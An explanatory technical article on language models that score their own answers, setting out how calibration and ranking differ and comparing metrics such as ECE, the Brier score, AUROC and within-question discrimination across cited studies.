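# Calibration and ranking in self-verifiers: how a model can order its answers well while its confidence departs from its accuracy

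## Self-verifiers and the scores they give

A self-verifier is a language model that scores the correctness of its own answers. The model first generates several answers to a question, each called a *candidate*. In a second prompt, the same model judges whether one candidate is correct. The score comes from its reply or from the probabilities behind that reply. A score read as the probability that the candidate is correct is called the model's *confidence*.

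A self-verifier's scores can be good in two ways. *Ranking* is good when correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. *Calibration* is good when the scores match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Neither guarantees the other, so a self-verifier can rank its answers well and still be far too confident in them.

### Why let a model check itself

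Answers are easy to sample, but trusted answers to compare them with are scarce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that human annotation is expensive and may offer little signal where models already outperform people. A stronger model could grade the answers, but a frontier model has no stronger model above it. The remaining option is for the model to grade its own answers, in the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Sudoku, the standard example, filling the grid takes search, but checking a full grid only takes a look along the rows, columns and boxes.

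Song and colleagues turned this hope into a quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. Take a model's answers, weight each one by the model's own score for it, and subtract the accuracy before weighting from the accuracy after. In their notation,

gap(f) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f),

where f is the model, J its average accuracy, û the score it gives an answer, and w the rule that turns scores into weights. The simplest rule keeps every answer above a threshold and drops the rest. Their illustration has five answers to one sum: what does someone on $12 an hour earn for 50 minutes of babysitting? Three answers give the correct $10, so accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, and the gap is 6.7 points. The verifier threw away a good answer and let a bad one through, and filtering still helped. All it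 takes is that weight and correctness go together, on average, among the answers to each question.

Whether a model gains from checking its own answers depends on the task and the model. On grade-school mathematics, Song and colleagues found positive gaps for medium and large models that reasoned in writing before scoring, and gaps at or below zero for nearly all the smallest. On trivia questions, the gap stayed under one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. They suggest that a model can't use a fact it never learned to check an answer. On small sudokus, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points from its own checking, while the smaller ones gained nothing. So even when a problem is easier to verify than to solve, a particular model may not benefit from checking its answers.

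Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with a closely related measure, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of all answers. Of the arrangements they tried, having a model check its own answers gave the smallest gains, and these were minimal for the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek. They suspect that these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. These keyword counts fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. The study also used models off the shelf, whereas *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to write and verify proofs. That model reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation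 at answering time.

### Logits, temperature and P(True)

To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the only options were "True" and "False", with logits 2 and 0, "True" would have a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

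*Temperature* is a number that divides the logits before this step. A temperature of 2 halves them to 1 and 0, and the probability of "True" falls to 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles them, and the probability rises to 0.98. "True" remains more likely than "False" at any temperature. Changing the temperature can also make a verifier much more confident about a set of candidates scored this way without changing their order, because it scales every difference between the two logits by the same factor.

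The score in that example is called P(True) and comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt repeated the question, gave the model's own answer as the "proposed answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. They took the probability of "(A)" without having the model write anything. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, describes a more careful version that pools the logits of all common spellings of "True" and, separately, of "False", then passes the difference through the logistic function.

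P(True) is the probability that the model continues this prompt with "True" rather than "False". Whether it matches how often the answer is correct is an empirical question. Kadavath and colleagues found little support for a match when the prompt held no worked examples, with typical scores near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of correct from incorrect answers, an early sign that the two can change independently.

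### Other ways to get a score

Using the probability of the answer itself as the score requires no second prompt. The product of the answer's token probabilities is again a true probability, the chance that the model writes that exact string after the given text. It is a poor measure of correctness because "Washington" and "George Washington" may both be right, yet they split the probability between them. Long answers also get tiny values, so many researchers take the geometric mean over tokens. This removes the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of the string.

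The score also depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five models and four datasets. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Scores after the bare question understated accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, while scores after the original prompt overstated it in all 20.

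In multiple-choice tests, the softmax can run over the options instead, so the probabilities of the listed answers sum to one. Phalod compared P(True) with a score of this type, and neither was better in every case. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on hard science questions, the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one was 0.555 with the option score and 0.886 with P(True). For the much smaller TinyLlama on questions built around common misconceptions, it was 0.562 with the option score and 0.363 with P(True), which is below the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

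A user can also ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. A reply of "90" is text that looks like a probability, but nothing in the way the model produces it ties it to how often its answers are correct. The number also reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the model's internal activity just after the answer explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence (38% at the best layer) that token probabilities leave unexplained.

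The confidence scores that models state are coarse and tend to be too high. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) attributes the coarseness to lost information, since the user sees the digits the model wrote but not the probabilities it gave to other digits. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model given cases designed to be uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models for their confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, and exceeded the models' own token probabilities on the same questions by 25 to 60 points. On easier tests, stated numbers were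 often no worse calibrated than token probabilities, so asking for a number does not always produce this excess. Models also sometimes fail to give a number; with one wording of the prompt, a Mistral model gave a readable figure in 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test.

Finally, the verifier can give a verdict, accept or reject, usually after some written reasoning. A single verdict doesn't show how confident the verifier is, and treating "accept" as 1 amounts to claiming certainty. Repeating the verification many times and taking the share of acceptances would give a graded score, but it takes more compute, so Song and colleagues sampled only one verification per answer. They also tried ratings from 1 to 10, which are graded, but there is no more reason to treat these as probabilities than there is for a stated percentage. The most common rating was 10 for every model they plotted.

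### The model's own answers and another model's

A separate judge model can use any of these methods. A self-verifier differs in that the same weights produced the answer, so whatever caused an error in the answer may also cause one in the check. Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that smaller models' samples were easier for models of all sizes to sort into right and wrong.

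A second effect, unrelated to shared mistakes, comes from the markers that show a chat model whether the user or the assistant wrote a piece of text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models identical answers, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. On average, confidence was higher for the assistant's version by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with a scale of words. They tested all four options of each question, including ones the model would not have chosen, which separates the effect of the label from that of actual authorship. A self-verifier in an ordinary chat sees its answer labelled as its own, unlike a judge that reads another model's answer in the user's turn. They propose moving the self-verifier's answer into the user's turn to avoid this label.

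### Where the score enters

Self-verifiers recur in three settings. In the simplest, the model *chooses among samples* by writing several candidates, scoring them and returning the one with the highest score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the scores to weight a vote. It divides each score by a temperature, applies the softmax across the candidates, and adds up the weights for each distinct answer. Suppose two candidates answer 12 with scores of 0.5 each, and a third answers 15 with a score of 0.95. At a temperature of 1, 12 wins with 56% of the weight. At 0.2, 15 wins with 83%. Very high temperatures give an ordinary majority vote, and very low ones select the answer with the highest score. Adding 0.04 to all three scores would change none of these weights. With P(True) as the score, a weighted vote over ten candidates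 did as well as an unweighted vote over 18.6, and each check used about twenty tokens of prompt and one token of output.

In a *refinement loop*, the score determines when to stop. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe the procedure in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The model answers, and a verifier, which may be the same model with a different prompt, returns a verdict and written criticism. If the verdict is "reject", the model uses the criticism to revise its answer, and the verifier checks the revision. The loop ends at the first "accept" or after a fixed number of rounds, without any change to the model's weights. An unwarranted "accept" does more damage here than a low-quality vote does among many samples, because it ends the search with a wrong answer.

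*Self-training* changes the model's weights. In the version that Song and colleagues study, the model samples many answers to each question, trains on those whose scores pass a threshold, and repeats the process with its updated weights. Each round of training therefore changes the model that gives the next round's scores. Some loops don't filter the answers. In the standard loop in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), a model answers 3,000 questions, trains on all of its answers and repeats this for five rounds. Confidence plays no part in choosing the training data, but it can still shift because each round changes the weights that produce it.

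### A good chooser with bad numbers

Suppose a model writes two candidate answers to each of 100 questions. For 60 questions, one candidate is right and the other is wrong. For the remaining 40, both are wrong. The model scores the right candidate 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90 when there is a right one, and otherwise gives one wrong candidate 0.95 and the other 0.90. Picking the higher-scored candidate yields 60 correct answers, the most possible from these candidates. But every answer the model returns has a score of 0.95, so a user who reads the score as the probability that the answer is correct expects 5 mistakes and gets 40.

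Sumit and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 600 multiple-choice questions before any self-training. Its mean confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, was 96.3%, but it answered only 57.3% correctly. A randomly chosen correct answer still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time.

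## Calibration and ranking are separate properties

Each answer from Qwen3-1.7B has a score s between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's calibration and ranking figures both come from these two numbers.

### Calibration, strict and weak

Draw an answer at random and call its score S and its outcome Y. The verifier is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

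for every score s that it gives. The definition concerns groups of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the case of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell from its scores which answers are wrong.

A weaker condition than calibration requires only that mean confidence equal accuracy (E[S] = Pr(Y = 1)). Calibration implies this condition, because averaging both sides of its definition over all scores gives accuracy on the left and mean confidence on the right. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose 50 answers score 1 and 40 of them are correct, while another 50 score 0 and 10 of them are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 50%, even though all 100 scores indicate certainty and 20 of them are wrong. The *signed calibration gap*, mean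 confidence minus accuracy, is zero because overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling by taking absolute values group by group. In theory it is E|S − Pr(Y = 1 | S)|, the average distance between a score and the accuracy of the answers that share it. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute

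ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, accₘ is their accuracy and confₘ their mean confidence. The verifier that only used 0 and 1 has an ECE of 0.2. With a single bin, the formula reduces to the size of the signed calibration gap, so cancelling returns in full. With more bins the ECE can only be as large or larger. Its value therefore depends on the choice of bins, and in small samples it also tends to be too high.

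The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Some papers, including *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), use a version that sums the squared differences over all the answer options and runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. Write S⁺ for the score of a random correct answer and S⁻ for the score of a random wrong one. Then

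AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win by betting that, in a pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, 0.5 is what random scoring would give, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The pairs usually mix answers to different questions, whereas within-question ranking compares only candidate answers to the same question.

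### Why a rise in confidence can leave AUROC unchanged

Suppose we replace every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function. For any correct answer i and any wrong answer j, g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, and g(sᵢ) = g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ = sⱼ. Each pair therefore counts as 1, ½ or 0 as before, so the AUROC, which is the average over all pairs, stays the same.

The proof doesn't limit how much the confidences can change. A map that squeezes the whole range from 0 to 1 into 0.98 to 0.99 preserves the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that inflating every confidence by the same amount does too. But the map must be strictly increasing. Histogram binning, a calibration method that gives all the scores in a range the same new value, turns ordered pairs into ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that a version of this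 method gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases.

### When temperature can change the order

Whether a change of temperature preserves the order of a model's scores depends on how many options share the softmax. For a true/false check, let Δ be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". At temperature T the score is

s = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

This rises with Δ at every positive T, which is why a single temperature never reorders P(True) scores.

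With three or more options, the confidence in the top one also depends on how the remaining probability splits among its rivals:

s = 1/(1 + Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ/T)),

where Δⱼ is the lead of the top option over rival j. No single number now fixes the score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two questions and three options each. The logits are (−2, −3, −3) for question A and (0, −0.1, −3) for question B. At a temperature of 1 the model is more confident on A, by 0.576 to 0.512. At a temperature of 3 it is more confident on B, by 0.428 to 0.411.

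On A, the top option's logit is 1 higher than both rivals'. On B, it is barely higher than one rival's and far higher than the other's. At low temperatures only the closest rival matters, so the top option gets a higher probability on A. At high temperatures all the options regain some weight, and the top option's probability depends on how far its logit exceeds the average of all three. That gap is 0.67 on A and 1.03 on B, so the top option gets a higher probability on B.

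Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, partly because two confidence curves can only cross at isolated temperatures. This part of the argument is weak, since a single crossing reverses the order over a whole range of temperatures. In their example, the curves cross at a temperature of about 1.7, and B has the higher confidence at every temperature above that. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. On a standard 100-class image dataset, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE of three networks and barely changed how well the networks' confidence separated right from wrong predictions.

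The exception matters for confidence taken from the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, the kind Sumit and colleagues measured in Qwen3-1.7B. It doesn't apply if the score is the largest logit or the difference between the two largest logits. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that temperature doesn't change the ranking in those cases.

### One hundred answers, scored three ways

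A verifier scores 100 answers. It gives 50 of them a score of 0.8, and 40 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.2, and 10 of those are correct. Each score matches its group's accuracy, so the verifier is calibrated.

The 50 correct and 50 wrong answers form 2,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 of them, the correct answer scores 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. In 10 × 10 = 100, the scores are reversed. The remaining 800 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so AUROC is (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80.

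If every score of 0.8 is raised to 0.99 and every 0.2 to 0.70, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But scores now exceed accuracy by 19 points in the upper group and 50 points in the lower group, an average of 34.5. In a last variant, all 100 answers get a score of 0.5.

| Scores | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
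| Inflated (0.99 and 0.70) | 0.845 | 0.80 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| Constant (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The calibrated score has the same AUROC as the inflated score and the same ECE as the constant score, even though the constant score is useless for choosing between answers. Neither metric alone can therefore distinguish all three scores.

Sarfati and colleagues found a close match to the first pair in a real system, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. For each of about 3,000 forecasts, they compared the model's stated percentage confidence with the output of a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The two scores separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but their ECEs were 0.093 for the stated percentages and 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts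 that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44%.

### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The Brier score distinguishes the three sets of scores in the table, but it rates the inflated set worse than the constant set, even though the inflated set ranks answers much better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that explain such results.

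Group the answers by score. Group k contains a share wₖ of the answers, all with score sₖ, and a fraction aₖ of them are correct. Overall accuracy is ā. Within a group, the mean squared difference between score and outcome is

(sₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ),

that is, the squared error of the score plus the variance of the outcomes around their own average. Now average over the groups. The variance of all the outcomes, ā(1 − ā), equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, so the within-group part is ā(1 − ā) − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)². This gives

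Brier = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The three terms are called *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so a high value is bad despite its name. Resolution is high when some groups of answers are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and peaks when half the answers are correct.

For the three sets of scores, the sums are:

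- calibrated: 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16
- inflated: 0.143 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.303
- constant: 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25

Inflation changed only the reliability term. No strictly increasing change of scores can affect resolution or uncertainty, because the same answers remain grouped together by score. The constant score has perfect reliability and no resolution. It does better than the inflated scores because their calibration error of 0.143 is larger than their resolution of 0.09.

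Resolution is close to ranking, but it ignores direction. Suppose a verifier reversed its scores, giving 0.2 to the group with 80% correct answers and 0.8 to the group with 20%. Resolution would still be 0.09, but the AUROC would be 0.20. The mistake would raise the reliability term to 0.36, giving a Brier score of 0.52.

The equation is exact only when every group contains a single score. Reasoning models give many different scores, so *Beyond Outcome Rewards* applies the decomposition to bins. Variation within the bins can leave a small remainder.

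### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

Suppose a verifier believes that an answer has a probability p of being correct, and reports q. Its expected Brier score for that answer is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The verifier's report does not affect the second term on the right. The first term is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so the verifier gets the best expected score by honestly reporting p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster can do no better in expectation than report her actual belief, and *strictly proper*, as the Brier score is, if every other report does worse.

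Even with unlimited data, honest scores are not the only ones that minimize expected calibration error (ECE), because a constant score equal to overall accuracy also gets an ECE of zero. With a finite sample, honest scores can do worse than a constant score. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider answers whose true probabilities of being correct are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One verifier knows these probabilities and reports them. Since no two are equal, each answer forms its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1, so the verifier's ECE is at least 1/3. Another verifier reports 0.5 every time. Its ECE is the distance between 0.5 and the accuracy of the sample, typically about 0.04 for 100 answers.

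Sorting the scores into bins reduces the honest verifier's penalty but doesn't reverse the comparison. Hartline and colleagues prove that a verifier can replace all its scores with their average without worsening ECE or any other calibration measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes. ECE doesn't get worse because errors in opposite directions cancel when all the scores are in one group.

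A forecaster that learns outcomes along the way can also lower its ECE by misreporting its confidence, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes. Suppose it has given 0.5 to ten coin-flip answers, and six were correct. If it then gives 0.5 to two answers it knows are wrong, the group becomes 6 correct out of 12 and its ECE falls to zero. Honest scores of 0 for those two answers would have left the group at 60% correct. The Brier score penalizes the misreporting, because each false report adds a squared error of 0.25 and an honest one adds nothing.

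The Brier score can't take ECE's place because it doesn't measure calibration alone. The calibrated and constant scores in the table are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.25. Hartline and colleagues therefore built a calibration measure that honest reports do minimise. They split the answers at a random cutoff between 0 and 1, separating scores below the cutoff from those at or above it. In each part, they add up score minus outcome and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by n², and average over all cutoffs. The calibrated and constant scores both get zero, and the inflated scores get about 0.105. Honest reports minimise this measure because its expected value is the error against the true probabilities plus a sampling term that doesn't depend on the scores.

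Their proof covers a verifier that scores a whole batch of answers before any outcome is known. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* shows that when outcomes arrive one by one, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful and still meet the basic requirements of vanishing for calibrated forecasts and not vanishing for miscalibrated ones.

### The four combinations in practice

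The distinction matters because a model can rank its answers well without being well calibrated. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) compared ECE and AUROC across nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using their own confidence score. The average correlation was −0.147, which they call negligible, though nine models are too few to estimate it precisely. When they varied the settings of their method, the correlation was 0.489, so settings that improved ranking tended to worsen calibration. No agreed threshold separates good values of ECE or AUROC from bad ones, but there are clear examples of each combination of good or bad calibration with good or bad ranking.

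Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's internal activity while the model solved about 4,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on 580 solutions to problems from harder competitions. The probe ranked the solutions well and was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The best alternatives without a probe had an AUROC of 0.752 and an ECE of 0.270. However, the probe learned from trusted answers, which a model left to judge itself doesn't have.

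A model can be poor at both ranking and calibration. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) asked models whether their own solutions to competition mathematics problems were correct, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the model's confidence. Llama-3-1B solved 3.3% of the problems. Its AUROC was 0.525, little better than chance, and its ECE was 0.841. Underconfidence can account for very little of that error because so few answers were correct, so the model's mean confidence must have been above 80%.

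*Poor ranking and good calibration.* In the same study, Yeom and colleagues trained Qwen-3-1.7B to judge solutions as well as write them, then blended its weights with the original model's. The resulting model solved 43% of the problems, with an AUROC of only 0.543. After they adjusted the temperature, its ECE was 0.018. The adjustment could not have changed the AUROC, because the score comes from just two options, and changing the temperature keeps such scores in the same order.

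Scores like these have to be nearly constant. If a calibrated verifier gives some answers 0.3 and others 0.6, the answers with 0.6 are correct twice as often, so its AUROC is above 0.5. Perfect calibration therefore rules out ranking below chance, which means calibration and ranking are not fully independent. TinyLlama's P(True) scores in Phalod's test had an AUROC of 0.363, so they could not have been calibrated.

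Li and colleagues also tested the probability that a model assigns to its entire response, including the reasoning. On competition mathematics, this score ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated, with an average AUROC of 79.0% and an ECE of 50.0%. They had balanced the test so that half the answers were correct. Because the probability of a long text is practically zero, the scores were about 50 percentage points below the accuracy. The ranking was good because wrong solutions tended to be longer and therefore less probable. Much of the advantage disappeared where correct and wrong responses were closer in length.

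That model was underconfident, and its score involved no self-verification. Yeom and colleagues report a more relevant case, in which ranking improved while calibration worsened. They trained Qwen-3-4B for three rounds on its own solutions that reached the known correct answer. The AUROC of its yes/no score rose from 0.676 to 0.765, while its ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273. The Brier score worsened from 0.232 to 0.283. Accuracy changed from 40.7% to 43.2%, which adds only 0.004 to the uncertainty term. The rest of the Brier increase must come from worse reliability or lower resolution, and the better ranking makes lower resolution unlikely. On Qwen-3-8B, the same training slightly lowered both AUROC, from 0.727 to 0.710, and ECE, from 0.196 to 0.179.

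## Ranking answers to one question and across questions

When AUROC is pooled over many questions, most pairs consist of a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. A verifier can order such a pair correctly just because the first question was easier. Telling easy questions from hard ones doesn't help a self-verifier choose among its own candidates, because they all answer the same question.

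Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities by splitting the pairs:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. This share is typically tiny. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 100 questions and gets five right every time. Its answers form 250,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, but only 2,500 of these stay within a question, so λ is 1%. With one answer per question, which Bulut calls the standard design, λ is zero. The pooled figure then tells us nothing directly about choosing between candidates.

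### Scores that only reflect difficulty

A model's confidence scores can rank answers well across questions but fail to rank answers to the same question, as a thought experiment from Taubenfeld and colleagues shows. In it, a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, whichever answer it gives, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. If the test has as many easy questions as hard ones, the scores also have a pooled AUROC of 0.95. But they are useless for choosing among a question's candidate answers, because those all have the same score.

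To measure the missing ability, Taubenfeld and colleagues define *within-question discrimination* (WQD). For each question, pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. Then add up over questions:

WQD = Σ_q (pairs won in question q) / Σ_q (|R_q⁺| · |R_q⁻|),

where R_q⁺ is the set of correct answers to question q and R_q⁻ the set of wrong ones. A question with 15 correct and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct answers and a single wrong one contributes 29. Evenly split questions therefore count for most. Taken literally, the formula gives no credit for ties, so the scores in the thought experiment would get 0 where a within-question AUROC would be 0.5.

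### The best-calibrated score was the worst chooser

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four datasets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question and scored them in four ways. The last column of the table shows how many answers an ordinary majority vote needed to match a confidence-weighted vote of ten answers.

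| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | WQD | Answers needed without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Of the four methods, asking the model to state its confidence as 0 or 1 gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but helped the vote least. A low ECE is easier to reach with a two-valued score because only two values have to match the accuracy of the answers that received them, but such a score can't separate two candidates that both got a 1. Ranking the methods by within-question discrimination (WQD) gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped the vote.

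The table's ECE and Brier scores were computed after fitting a temperature to the confidences, so they don't measure the calibration of the models' original confidences. The table also covers only four methods, and they don't show a simple trade-off between calibration and choosing well. P(True) was best at choosing answers and had the second-lowest ECE, so the results show that ECE is a poor guide to choosing, not that good calibration gets in the way. The 52.2% also suggests that ties counted as half in practice, because scores of only 0 or 1 tie often and would rarely win more than half of all pairs outright.

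A WQD of 62.3% is well short of reliable, but the confidence scores do partly reflect the quality of the answers. For Gemma2-9B on competition mathematics, the correct answer had the higher P(True) score more often as the gap between the two scores grew. Two evaluators who saw neither the scores nor the correct answers also checked 90 responses for signs of poor reasoning. They found them in 67% of the responses with the lowest confidence among three answers to a question, and in 33% of those with the highest.

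Even perfect ranking within a question doesn't guarantee that a weighted vote will pick the correct answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe five answers, four of which give the same wrong result. If each wrong answer has a score of 1 and the correct one a score of 2, the wrong result wins by 4 to 2. Returning the highest-scored answer would have given the correct result.

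### How much of a pooled AUROC comes from difficulty

Zhou and colleagues measured both the same-question and different-question parts of the pooled AUROC. They sampled 512 answers to each of 258 mathematics and science questions from five reasoning models. They scored each answer by the gap between the logits of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the whole response. This score needs no second prompt, so it takes less compute than self-verification. A correct answer outscored a wrong one in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the different-question figure, because 99% of the pairs compared answers to different questions.

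Some of that advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. A related measure uses the average scores of whole questions to test how well a model ranks questions by difficulty. It was 0.740, but fell to 0.666 when Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers. The within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 was small enough to be chance.

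A score can do well on the pooled measure while ranking every correct answer below every wrong answer to the same question. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without reading them. Each solution's score was the share of the model's *other* solutions to the same problem that were correct. Suppose three of five solutions are correct. Each correct solution scores 0.50, because two of the other four are correct, while each wrong one scores 0.75, because three of the other four are. The AUROC within a problem is therefore 0, but the pooled AUROC was 0.873. A verifier couldn't use this score, since it requires the answer key, but the result shows how high the pooled AUROC can be when a score reflects only differences in difficulty between problems.

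Bulut then rebuilt a published test of a probe applied after only the first four tokens of a solution. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, within the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong solutions to compare. Four tokens is very early to judge a solution, though, and a self-verifier reads a finished one.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, provide a closer test, because their probe reads the model's internal activity after the reasoning and just before the answer. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks. They had fitted the probe on training questions from one of these, TriviaQA, and on that benchmark the Qwen probe had an ECE of 0.015 and a pooled AUROC of 0.948. Across the four benchmarks,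 the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. It was lower than the pooled AUROC on every benchmark, by 0.07 to 0.24.

Picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote, and far worse than always picking a correct answer when there was one. Scoring each answer by how often the model repeated it gave within-question AUROCs of 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. The models' stated confidence gave lower AUROCs, 0.596 for Qwen and 0.544 for Ministral.

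Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's score as their confidence. In one version, each answer's label was its own probe score. In another, it was the average score of all the answers to that question. On the three benchmarks not used in training, averaging lowered the ECE from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral, and pooled AUROC barely changed. Removing the differences between answers to the same question from the labels thus harmed neither of the usual measures. The Ministral result is more informative because the two sets of labels were nearly the same for Qwen.

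Other evidence suggests that the weakness isn't universal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared correct attempts only with incorrect attempts at questions that had the same difficulty score. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. This is a looser control than comparing answers to one question, since two equally difficult questions can differ in other ways that affect both confidence and accuracy. But the result makes it unlikely that stated confidence reflects difficulty alone.

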